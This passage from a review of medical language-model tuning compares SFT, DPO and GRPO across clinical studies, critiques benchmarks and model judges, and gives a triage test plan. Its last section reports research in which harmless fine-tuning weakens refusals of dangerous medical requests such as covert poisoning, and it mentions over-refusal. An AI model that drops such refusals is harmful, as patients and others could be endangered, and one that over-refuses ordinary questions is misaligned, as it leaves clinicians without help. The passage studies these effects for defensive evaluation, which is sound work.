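| Less catastrophic thinking | 3.90 | 4.02 | 4.22 |
| Coping | 3.51 | 3.66 | 4.21 |
| Coherence | 4.73 | 4.54 | 4.82 |

DPO improved the first three measures by three to six times as much as SFT did, and SFT made the replies less coherent. The researchers used the same training settings for both methods. However, SFT and DPO usually need different learning rates, so settings that suit one method can make the other perform worse. The infertility researchers, for instance, used a learning rate 100 times lower for DPO than for SFT.

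The loss of coherence resembles the forgetting that other researchers have seen after SFT. DPO may cause less forgetting because its training objective limits how far the model moves from the reference model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) provides some medical evidence for this. The researchers deliberately trained clinical biases into models, including one about race, so that others could practice detecting them. Among models that had learned the bias, those trained with DPO scored 0.10 to 0.17 higher on general medical accuracy than those trained with SFT, depending on the bias. The result suggests that DPO can change one behavior with less harm to the others than SFT.

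### Extracting facts from dental notes

In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) used language models to find 19 kinds of information in dental notes, such as medications, allergies and the stage of gum disease. Dental notes contain a lot of shorthand. Privacy rules kept these notes inside the university, so the researchers used models small enough to run there. Four dentists annotated 200 notes for training, and the researchers tested the models on 1,000 others.

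The researchers first had ten models write and refine their own prompts, then tuned each with SFT using QLoRA. Only the five models with an F1 above 0.6 after SFT went on to DPO. The researchers built the preference pairs from sentences that the SFT model had gotten wrong, with the dentists' annotation as the preferred answer and the model's mistake as the rejected one.

| Model | Measure | Untuned | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
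|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Precision | 0.798 | 0.616 | 0.948 |
| | Recall | 0.762 | 0.895 | 0.794 |
| | F1 | 0.780 | 0.730 | 0.864 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Precision | 0.736 | 0.571 | 0.925 |
| | Recall | 0.710 | 0.823 | 0.705 |
| | F1 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | 0.523 | 0.694 | 0.948 |
| | Recall | 0.761 | 0.838 | 0.701 |
| | F1 | 0.620 | 0.759 | 0.806 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Precision | 0.617 | 0.631 | 0.799 |
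| | Recall | 0.329 | 0.706 | 0.646 |
| | F1 | 0.429 | 0.666 | 0.714 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Precision | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.910 |
| | Recall | 0.803 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| | F1 | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.020 |

After SFT, the two Qwen models found more of the facts but also reported many that were not there, and their F1 fell. DPO then raised precision sharply in every model. Chuang and colleagues write that it largely preserved the recall gained from SFT, but this is true only of OLMo. Qwen 14B kept about a quarter of its gain, and Qwen 7B and Llama ended with lower recall than before any tuning. For a research database, the higher precision may be worth the lost recall. A clinic that wants to catch every drug allergy might prefer the SFT model and have someone check its output.

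The training data may have caused some of the over-extraction, because the fact appeared far more often in it than in real notes. For SFT, the researchers used three sentences without the fact for every sentence with it, but the ratio in real notes can be as high as 167 to 1. Training on a more realistic mix would be an obvious step to try before DPO, but the study did not include it.

After DPO, Gemma extracted almost nothing. If most of the SFT model's errors were false alarms, most of the preferred answers would have been that the sentence contained nothing relevant, and a model can lower the loss by giving that answer every time. Likelihood displacement is another possible cause. Chuang and colleagues used the same settings for all the models and suggest that these settings may not have suited Gemma. The failure was easy to see in the test results, but a team that looked only at precision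 would have missed it because precision was very high.

The study applied DPO only to models that did well enough after SFT, so it cannot show whether DPO would have made up for a weak SFT result. Doing well after SFT did not guarantee doing well after DPO, since Gemma had passed the same threshold as the other models. All the notes came from one institution.

### Planning infertility treatment

DPO did badly in a study with much longer answers. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. From a patient's history and test results, the model had to name the type of infertility and the initial diagnosis, choose among 11 treatments and 12 drug regimens for stimulating the ovaries, and set the starting dose. It also had to explain its reasoning. The example decisions came from the hospital's records,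 and a language model wrote the example explanations because having doctors write thousands would have cost too much.

The researchers tuned OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model built on Llama 3, with SFT. They then trained copies of it further with DPO and with GRPO, using 1,678 cases chosen to include many that the SFT model got wrong.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility, accuracy | 92.57% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
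| Treatment, accuracy | 73.81% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Drug regimen, accuracy | 63.70% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| Initial diagnosis, at least one correct | 87.45% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Initial diagnosis, all correct | 16.08% | 4.63% | 20.32% |
| Average error in starting dose (units) | 43.88 | 45.12 | 44.94 |

DPO changed most of the scores only slightly, but the share of cases with at least one correct initial diagnosis fell by more than half. The researchers think the signal was too weak because the two long answers in each pair shared much of their text. A weak signal would explain a lack of improvement, but it is harder to see why it would make the model worse at something it already did well. Likelihood displacement explains the drop better, since it tends to be worst when the two answers are similar.

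The researchers' choice of pairs may also have done harm. They always used the recorded decision as the preferred answer and the SFT model's output as the rejected one, even for 300 cases in which the model had chosen the right treatment and regimen. In those cases, DPO trained the model away from a largely correct answer. Chuang and colleagues avoided this problem by building pairs only from mistakes.

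GRPO's lead of 0.45 points in average accuracy is small. With about 820 test patients and three decisions each, it is about 11 of 2,460 decisions, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance. According to the preprint, they also ran the SFT model on both the training and the test patients when collecting cases for DPO and GRPO. If any test patients remained in that data, the scores for both methods are too high.

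Doctors then compared answers for 100 cases without knowing where each had come from. They chose the SFT model's answer as the best in 51.2 percent of cases, GRPO's in 26.2 percent and the original doctor's decision in 22.7 percent. They also rated the SFT model slightly higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and for the feasibility of its treatment plans (4.21 against 4.09). GRPO's answers contained invented or irrelevant information less often, in 15.0 percent of cases compared with 18.6 percent. The comparison did not include DPO.

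What GRPO rewarded may explain the doctors' choice. The score covered the type of infertility, the treatment, the regimen and the dose, but not the explanation. SFT had trained the model to imitate complete explanations, but nothing in the GRPO stage kept them clear.

A psychiatric study suggests that a different reward can improve explanations. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an evidence-guided reinforcement learning framework in aligning light-parameter large language models*, developed ClinMPO, a form of GRPO in which a second model scores the reasoning. The second model gives up to two points for each of five clinical elements, including symptoms, differential diagnosis and treatment, and one point each for clarity and organization, and deducts a point if either is poor. Three clinicians compared answers to 521 questions without knowing which model had written them. They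 judged ClinMPO's answers to have fewer clinical errors than the untuned model's in 48.9 percent of cases and to be clearer in 63.9 percent. They did not rate the SFT model's answers, so it is unknown whether they would also have preferred ClinMPO's answers to those.

ClinMPO was more accurate than SFT and ordinary GRPO at all four model sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The test had 1,737 multiple-choice questions that most or many of 13 language models had failed. The largest ClinMPO model got 31.4 or 32.4 percent right, depending on the version of the paper, and 300 medical students averaged 30.8 percent. In one version, the average gain over the untuned models was 1.6 points for SFT, 1.8 for GRPO and 2.7 for ClinMPO. Lin and colleagues did not test DPO, so their results apply only to the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

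### Interviewing patients

SFT can make a model worse at conversation, and in one case DPO reversed the decline. In *DongYuan* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues built a model to diagnose digestive disorders by combining traditional Chinese and Western medicine. The model had to diagnose patients from a description and also interview them, choosing each question based on earlier answers. The researchers tuned Qwen3 14B with SFT, then with DPO on 12,800 preference pairs.

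| Task (score from 0 to 1) | Untuned | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.550 | 0.700 | 0.746 |
| Interviewing | 0.570 | 0.466 | 0.607 |
| Knowledge of Chinese medicine | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.876 |
| Knowledge of Western medicine | 0.685 | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| Medical safety | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Medical ethics | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

To make the preference pairs, experts picked good answers from the SFT model, then introduced typical errors, such as a gap in the logic or a missing piece of evidence, to create the rejected versions. The two answers in each pair therefore had the same style and differed mainly in the error. DPO-Clin recommended similar pairs for X-ray reports.

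Li and colleagues mixed some of the SFT examples into the DPO stage, which may have protected against displacement but also makes the result harder to interpret. The preference pairs came from patients whose records the researchers had not used for SFT, so the final model had learned from more cases as well as by a different method. The improvement in knowledge of Chinese medicine, for example, could come from the extra cases or from DPO. A model judge graded the diagnoses, and the clinical part of the test used only 100 patients.

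### Choosing a method

SFT is the sensible starting point for all of these tasks because it takes fewer resources than DPO, which usually starts from an SFT model anyway. If SFT performs poorly, a team should first try other learning rates and check its training mix, because either could account for some of DPO's apparent advantage.

DPO is worth trying when the SFT model keeps making a mistake that the team can describe and collect examples of, such as reporting drugs the patient does not take. Preference pairs made from those mistakes take little work to produce if the correct answers already exist. The team should leave out cases the model got right and compare the DPO model with an SFT model given the same amount of extra training on the same patients. It should also keep the original SFT model, since DPO can damage a skill that the pairs were not meant to change.

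The case for using DPO for long explanations and treatment plans is currently weak. GRPO is an alternative if a program can check the model's decisions, but doctors should read the model's explanations before a hospital chooses GRPO over SFT.

| Task | Evidence | Likely choice | How much it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying text by a clear written rule | F1 of 0.97 to 0.98 after SFT, no gain from DPO | SFT | One study (Savage and colleagues) |
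| Classifying by numeric cutoffs | Neither method helped | Ordinary code | One study (the preprint by Savage and colleagues) |
| Triaging messages | DPO improved three of four results, but SFT may have been undertrained | SFT with several learning rates, then DPO | One study, with one physician's labels |
| Extracting facts | DPO raised F1 in four of five models and ruined the fifth | SFT, then DPO on the model's own errors if it reports too much | One direct comparison (Chuang and colleagues) |
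| Answering exam questions | DPO added 7 to 8 points in larger models and 1.4 in a tiny one | SFT, then DPO | Two studies (Savage and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues) |
| Summarizing notes | DPO added 0.10 to 0.13 points out of 5, graded by GPT-4 | SFT, with DPO only if clinicians prefer the result | One study (Savage and colleagues) |
| Planning treatment with an explanation | DPO more than halved correct diagnoses, and doctors preferred SFT to GRPO | SFT | One study of infertility |
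| Answering questions about medical images | Matched SFT gave similar gains to DPO | SFT | One benchmark with two models |
| Interviewing patients | Scores fell after SFT and recovered with DPO | SFT, then DPO | One study (Li and colleagues), with different patients in each stage |
| Supportive replies | DPO gained more than SFT, according to a model judge | DPO | One study, with no clinicians' ratings |

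## Measuring medical performance before clinical use

In the infertility study, the GRPO model was slightly more accurate than the SFT model, but doctors preferred the SFT model's answers. A model's apparent performance depends on the test, and the easiest tests to run are usually the least like clinical work.

### Exam questions

Exam questions are easy to use because a program can mark them. The best general models now get nearly all the standard ones right. In the audit by Hou and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 95.6 percent on MedQA, a set of US licensing exam questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) screened 388 medical benchmarks and ran eight models on the most promising ones. It dropped three knowledge tests because the top three models all scored at least 85 out of 100 on them.

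These tests also distinguish poorly between small models. Meditron3 8B, a medical model, scored 63.0 percent on MedQA, and Llama 3.1 8B, its starting model, scored 60.3. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences when they gave the models yes-or-no health questions along with a document that supported either the right or the wrong answer.

| Accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Meditron3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Meditron3 Qwen 7B |
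|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.3% | 63.0% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Health questions with a correct document | 70.0% | 91.1% | 76.7% | 87.6% |
| Health questions with an incorrect document | 37.8% | 60.8% | 54.7% | 41.5% |

Both medical models made better use of correct documents, but the one built on Qwen was easier to mislead than Qwen itself. A hospital that plans to use retrieval would learn more from this test than from MedQA. One weakness of the test is that the right answer was "no" in 73.5 percent of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored higher than Llama even when Llama had the correct document.

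A high exam score can also come from memory, because many exam questions are on the public web, where developers collect pretraining text. *LiveMedBench* (2026) is designed to avoid such leaks. Keeping a test private helps only if its contents are new. *InclusionMed* keeps its 312 diagnostic cases private, but they are adapted from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a model may have been trained on the original report and its diagnosis. A hospital's own recent records are much less likely to be in a model's training data.

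The way a question presents its options also affects some models' accuracy. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the options in M-ARC, a small set of difficult questions, Grok 4's accuracy varied by 11 points between runs, compared with 2 points when the order was fixed. In another set of questions, adding a fifth, incorrect option and shuffling the order lowered accuracy, especially for smaller models. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Polish licensing exams in which accuracy fell by about 28 to 31 points after the researchers controlled for option order and guessing. Doctors do not get a list of options with each patient, so some of the skill these exams measure is useless in a clinic.

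Wrong answer keys can instead make a model's score too low. When experts reviewed GPT-5's apparent errors without knowing which model had written the answers, Hou and colleagues found that many came from outdated or ambiguous keys. Although a high exam score is weak evidence that a model can do clinical work, a low one is still a good reason to doubt its medical knowledge.

### Word overlap in summaries

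A text has no single correct summary, so researchers often count the words that a model's summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 is the F1 score for shared words. In this invented example, the reference summary is "Treated for pneumonia with antibiotics and discharged home in good condition. Stop warfarin."

| Model's summary | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Treated for pneumonia with antibiotics and discharged home in good condition." | 11 | 0.92 |
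| "Pneumonia resolved on antibiotics. Went home well. Must not take warfarin." | 4 | 0.33 |

The first summary scores almost three times as high as the second, even though it leaves out the instruction to stop a blood thinner, an omission that could lead to a serious bleed. ROUGE-1 gives "warfarin" no more weight than "in". Scores that compare meaning instead of exact words handle synonyms better, but Warner and colleagues point out that they lack the world knowledge of a language model.

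Overlap also depends on length and style. When Hou and colleagues asked models to simplify biomedical abstracts, GPT-4 had an overlap score of 0.486 and the newer GPT-5 only 0.221, a drop they attribute to GPT-5's long explanations. A team can use overlap to check whether a tuned model has learned the house style, but it needs a fact checklist like the one described earlier to find omissions.

### Conversations graded by rubric

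A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a comparable Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, but models generated most of the conversations. A model judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out, each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and the score for a conversation is

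score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

Suppose a patient writes about chest pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 6 for naming warning signs and 4 for plain language, and subtracts 8 for suggesting an antacid first. A clear reply that lists the warning signs but never mentions an ambulance scores 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but also suggests an antacid first scores 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. The benchmark averages scores over all conversations, so good replies in other conversations can hide both failures. A team that writes its own rubrics should count failures on the critical criteria separately.

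HealthBench no longer distinguishes well between current models. The *InclusionMed* researchers dropped it because the scores of their eight models had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. They kept a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations based on clinicians' questions and adjusts scores for length. The ten best models in their overall ranking had these scores:

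| Type of question | Median score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating with patients | 69.1 | 51.3 to 82.0 |
| Clinical decisions | 55.5 | 41.9 to 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 21.0 to 62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 27.6 to 56.3 |

The rubrics also have flaws. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for letting physicians choose and weight criteria without linking them to medical evidence. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined criteria in HealthBench Professional that give full points for "at least one of the following". They split these into separate items, divided the points equally and had the same judge grade the same replies again. In one test, scores fell by 15.9 points on the affected conversations, though the physicians may have meant that one item was enough. Splitting all the combined criteria, including those that required every item, changed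 the overall scores of six models by less than 3 points and left their ranking unchanged. Absolute scores on such a benchmark are therefore less reliable than comparisons between models.

### Tasks on real records

Clinical notes are full of abbreviations, gaps and copied text, and HealthBench doesn't use them. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has 87 tasks built from 59 collections of clinical text in nine languages. Most use hospital notes or case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. The tasks range from triage to billing codes.

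The best of 95 models scored 44.8 out of 100 without examples in the prompt and 55.5 with five examples. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. The overall score is hard to interpret because it averages a different measure for each task. A team testing a tuned model can learn more from the effect of the examples. OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model, rose from 14.2 to 33.1 with five examples, so a test without them would have greatly understated its ability.

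MedHELM covers a wider range of work. Its tasks come from 35 benchmarks, 18 of them new, according to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmark studies. Warner and colleagues criticize MedHELM for relying heavily on restricted data, which prevents others from repeating the tests. However, restricted records are less likely to leak into pretraining data.

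Newer benchmarks test whether a model can act on a record as well as read it. PhysicianBench has 100 cases in an isolated record system, where the model must find information, make decisions, carry out actions such as placing orders, and document its work. The model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score that *InclusionMed* reported, at 62 percent. By the paper's counts, it passed about 91 percent of the individual checkpoints. With almost seven checkpoints per case, a small error rate at each one adds up to many failed cases.

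Most of this evidence with a known location comes from the United States. *InclusionMed* identified the location of 338 of the 1,034 tasks in its final selection, and 318 of those were American.

Even a benchmark built on real records tests a model with the benchmark's own prompt and tools. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a 2026 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration proposes testing a device as deployed, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A hospital would therefore test the model together with the hospital's own prompt, document search and software.

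### Blinded review by clinicians

In a blinded review, clinicians rate answers without knowing who or what wrote them. They can judge things that no answer key covers, such as whether a treatment plan is practical. Hou and colleagues had experts give blinded ratings of explanations from GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 averaged 3.38 for coherence and GPT-4o 2.93, and the ratings' reliability ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. In the CLEVER study described earlier, reliability for factual accuracy was only 0.08. Because reliability can differ this much between studies, a team needs to measure agreement on its own task.

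Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two, judged whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. They marked 77 percent of replies as meeting the criterion, and two people guessing at that rate would disagree about 35 percent of the time. The physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin. Disagreement was higher, at 25.8 percent, for criteria about referring patients to emergency care, which matter most in triage.

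Replacing strict or lenient physicians would not make ratings much more consistent, because differences between physicians explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in their judgments. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A clinic may therefore get more consistent ratings by giving reviewers the relevant history and a precise question. Some disagreement will remain, because missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

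Reviewers who are not told who wrote a text can still be influenced by its style. The experts who rated the nursing notes described earlier may have rewarded polished writing over accuracy. Reviewers should have the source record, because without it they will miss facts that the model left out. Their ratings cannot show whether patients do better, which requires the kind of trial covered in a later section.

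### How well model judges agree with clinicians

Clinicians' time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that did this. Where researchers compared the judge with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks.

On HealthBench, model judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. The usual measure is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4.1, the original judge, scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.672 for the physicians. For MedHELM, Borgohain and Mariathas cite a reliability of 0.47 for a panel of model judges and 0.43 among clinicians.

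Physicians agree with each other so poorly that matching them is a modest achievement. Two judges that both match physicians can also score the same model differently. On the part of HealthBench whose criteria physicians had agreed on, Gemma's scores for one model were 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's published scores. Scores from different judges should therefore not be compared directly.

In *LiveMedBench*, a judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores when it used a rubric and 0.26 when it did not, though only two physicians took part. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, three judges with rubrics gave average scores within 3 percent of one another on 200 cases. All the answers came from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test could not show whether a judge favors models related to it.

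That bias is one of several that Li and colleagues describe in their review. Judges may also prefer the first answer in a pair, the longer answer, or fluent text with weak reasoning. Researchers can reduce these biases by randomizing the order of answers, hiding which model wrote each one, controlling for length and combining several judges. But averaging the judges' scores won't remove a bias they share. Bias is a greater danger if researchers also used the same judge to choose the preference pairs for training.

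*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies and proposes matching the amount of validation to the clinical risk. At a minimum, a team should have clinicians grade a sample of its own cases and check how many of the harmful answers the LLM judge catches. Harmful answers are usually rare, so the judge can miss most of them and still agree with the clinicians on most cases.

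### What a small test can rule out

Suppose clinicians review 200 answers and find no harmful ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149

The test rules out a rate of harmful answers above about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but it does not rule out a rate of 1 percent. When a test finds no harmful answers, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. At 1,000 messages a day, a rate of 1.5 percent would mean 15 harmful answers a day.

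| Cases reviewed, none harmful | Highest rate not ruled out | Harmful answers per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A single harmful answer among the 200 would raise the limit to about 2.4 percent.

In a triage test, the number of urgent messages matters more than the total. If a test of 200 messages includes 20 urgent ones and the model catches them all, it could still miss up to 14 percent of urgent messages in clinical use. Savage and colleagues tested triage on 200 messages, which was enough to compare training methods but far too few to show that a model was safe.

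The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the messages the clinic will receive. It also assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful answer, which is doubtful given how often physicians disagree.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

McNemar's test compares two models that answer the same questions. It uses only the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. In this invented example, an untuned and a tuned model label the same 200 messages.

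| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model right | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Untuned model wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The tuned model is right 87 percent of the time and the untuned model 80 percent. Only the tuned model is right on 24 messages, and only the untuned model is right on 10. If the models were equally good, each of these 34 messages would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.4 percent of the time (*p* = 0.024). This is reasonable evidence that tuning helped.

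The same accuracies can give a different test result. If the tuned model had been right on 34 messages that the other model got wrong, and wrong on 20 that the other got right, the accuracies would still be 87 and 80 percent, but *p* would be about 0.08. Readers cannot run the test if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

The choice of analysis can change whether a method appears to improve performance. Yuan and colleagues tested a new prompting method with seven models, using 1,268 descriptions of epileptic seizures to identify where in the brain the seizures started. Six models had a higher F1 with the new method. The researchers repeatedly resampled the cases to estimate how much the difference could vary by chance. This supported an improvement in four models, but McNemar's test supported it in only one. The results can differ because McNemar's test compares accuracy, and F1 can change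 when accuracy doesn't. A team should choose its main measure and test before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to report whichever looks best.

McNemar's test can also compare the models on urgent messages alone. This is useful because a tuned model might be more accurate overall by labeling routine requests better while missing more emergencies.

### Patient groups, sites and later dates

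An average can hide poor performance for a smaller group. Suppose a test has 200 urgent messages, 180 in English and 20 in Spanish. If the model misses six English messages and four Spanish ones, its overall recall is 95 percent, but its recall for Spanish is only 80 percent. With only 20 Spanish messages, the 95 percent confidence interval for that figure runs from 56 to 94 percent. The team would need more Spanish messages to tell whether the model was safe for patients who write in Spanish.

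Differences between medical specialties can be just as large. On HealthBench Professional, Kimi K3 scored 51.8 in internal medicine and 25.4 in psychiatry, according to *InclusionMed*. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better in psychiatry than in internal medicine, so a hospital cannot assume that a model has the same weak areas as the last one it tested.

When a patient group is too small to test separately, a team can change only the patient's age, sex or first language in a message and check whether the label changes when it should not. This can reveal bias, but it does not replace testing on real messages, because patients from different groups may describe the same symptom differently.

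Testing a model at another site shows whether it learned medicine or local habits. The heart surgery summarizer described earlier did worse on lung patients than the same model before tuning. Even within one dataset, test cases can share descriptions or source publications with the labeled cases. Yuan and colleagues built a simple program that copied the answer from the most similar labeled case. It reached an F1 of 55.7 on the original split, but only 50.4 when the two sets could not share identical descriptions, and 49.0 when they also could not include cases from the same publication. Any model tested on the original split could have benefited from the same overlap.

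The test records should be more recent than the training records. Testing the model on the most recent month of records, held back from training, gives a rough idea of how quickly performance declines.

### Reporting the results

TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, is a checklist for studies of language models in health care. Its 19 main items cover details such as the model version, the prompts, the data and how people judged the output. CHART, from the same year, applies to studies of chatbots that give health advice. Neither sets a passing score, so a well-reported study can still describe an unsafe model.

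Better reporting would make results easier to check. Of the 388 benchmarks in the *InclusionMed* audit, only 104 came with enough material to reproduce them directly. For a tuned model, a report should also name the starting checkpoint, describe how the researchers separated training patients from test patients, and give the counts behind every percentage. A hospital can ask a vendor for the same information.

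### A minimum test plan for message triage

This plan is for a tuned model that labels patient messages as urgent or not urgent. The 2 percent limit is an example, and the clinic's clinicians should choose the actual limit.

1. **Set the limits first.** Define "urgent" in writing, with examples. Decide how many urgent messages the model may miss and how many false alarms staff can handle. Suppose the clinic wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the model misses fewer than 2 percent. It then needs at least 149 urgent messages with no misses, or 236 with one.

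2. **Collect new messages.** Take them at random from several weeks after the training period, and leave out patients whose messages were in the training data. If 5 percent are urgent, 236 urgent messages means collecting about 4,700 in total. Using keywords to find urgent messages would save time, but it would leave out the unusual ones that a model is most likely to miss.

3. **Label them independently.** Two clinicians read every message with the relevant history, without seeing the model's label, and a third settles disagreements. At one minute per message, each of the first two needs about 80 hours. Report how often they disagreed, especially about urgent messages.

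4. **Test the alternatives on the same messages.** Include the untuned model with its best prompt, the current sorting by staff and, if privacy rules allow, a strong commercial model. Use the exact prompt and software planned for the clinic. Compare the systems with McNemar's test, once for all messages and once for urgent ones.

5. **Report the errors by group.** Give recall and precision with confidence intervals for each clinic, language, age group and sex. Collect extra messages for small groups, but keep them out of the overall figures, which should reflect the clinic's normal mix.

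6. **Try small changes.** Reverse the order of the two labels in the prompt, add spelling mistakes and reword some urgent messages without changing their meaning. Run the original messages three times to see how often the label changes anyway.

7. **Read every missed urgent message.** Have clinicians judge what could have happened to the patient. If the team changes the model or prompt because of what it finds, it needs a new set of messages for the final test.

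8. **Repeat the test elsewhere.** Use a later month and, if the model will serve other clinics, messages from each of them. Tests with dangerous requests, which the next section covers, should use the same final version of the model.

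## How tuning changes refusals of dangerous medical requests

An instruct checkpoint has usually learned to refuse requests for help poisoning someone or taking a lethal overdose. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even if every training example is harmless, and a test of clinical accuracy won't detect the change. Training that strengthens refusals can cause over-refusal, where the model also declines or hedges on ordinary questions.

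### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

The SFT loss depends only on the reference answers. In a harmless dataset every prompt has a helpful answer, so training makes the model more likely to start answering whatever it receives. If the model also stops refusing dangerous requests, the loss does not rise, because the dataset contains no such requests.

For *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained the base checkpoint of Llama 2 7B to follow instructions and to respond safely to 7,774 harmful prompts. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 3.3 percent of the requests in a safety test. Further tuning on 16,000 summaries of chat conversations raised the rate to 29.7 percent, and tuning on 52,000 general instructions instead raised it to 32.3 percent. Tuning on just 100 harmless questions that asked for lists raised it to 69.7 percent,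 compared with 64.0 percent for 100 openly harmful examples.

Hsiung and colleagues suspected that refusals are more fragile when the new training data resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. They safety-trained one version of a model on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the new task and another on the 5,000 least similar. After tuning on general instructions, the first version gave harmful answers to 44.7 percent of requests and the second to 39.7 percent. The largest gap they report is 10.3 percentage points, in a model with 13 billion weights. Similarity seems to matter less than the tuning itself, and hospitals can rarely check for it because most developers do not publish their safety data.

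In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested two small models on 440 unsafe requests. Both complied with more of them after every kind of harmless tuning, but compliance rose much less when the smaller model was trained on answers it had written itself. The damage therefore seems to come from unfamiliar answers rather than the training procedure, as with the forgetting described earlier. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to base checkpoints. If they used those checkpoints, part of the increase may only show the models learning to answer requests of any kind.

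Tuning on medical exam questions may weaken refusals less than tuning on general instructions. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 tuned versions of eight chat models, mostly using LoRA and 1,600 examples. They counted refusals as weakened if a model complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. LoRA tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened refusals in all 21 versions of seven models, raising compliance by a median of 22 points. LoRA tuning on MedQA, the licensing exam questions, did not weaken refusals in any version. Training all the weights weakened refusals more than LoRA did.

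The tuned models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this information led to a refusal less often. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. Using activity at the end of the user's request, the classifier sorted at least 97.7 percent of requests correctly in every version. Using activity at the last token before the answer, it missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

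*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a conflicting result for MedQA. Standard LoRA tuning on these questions substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Cao and colleagues also tuned. The training settings, answer format or test requests could explain the difference. A modified training method that keeps the model's internal representation of refusal from shifting preserved refusals better but slightly reduced accuracy. Neither study used clinical notes or patient messages, so a hospital can't assume that tuning on its own data will leave refusals intact.

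### Dangerous requests in a medical setting

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedHarm, a set of 1,100 dangerous medical requests divided equally into ten categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose, illicit drug use and harm to a pregnancy. Language models drafted the requests, and people with medical backgrounds removed implausible ones and rewrote the rest. About 40 percent of the requests have a professional pretext, such as forensic work.

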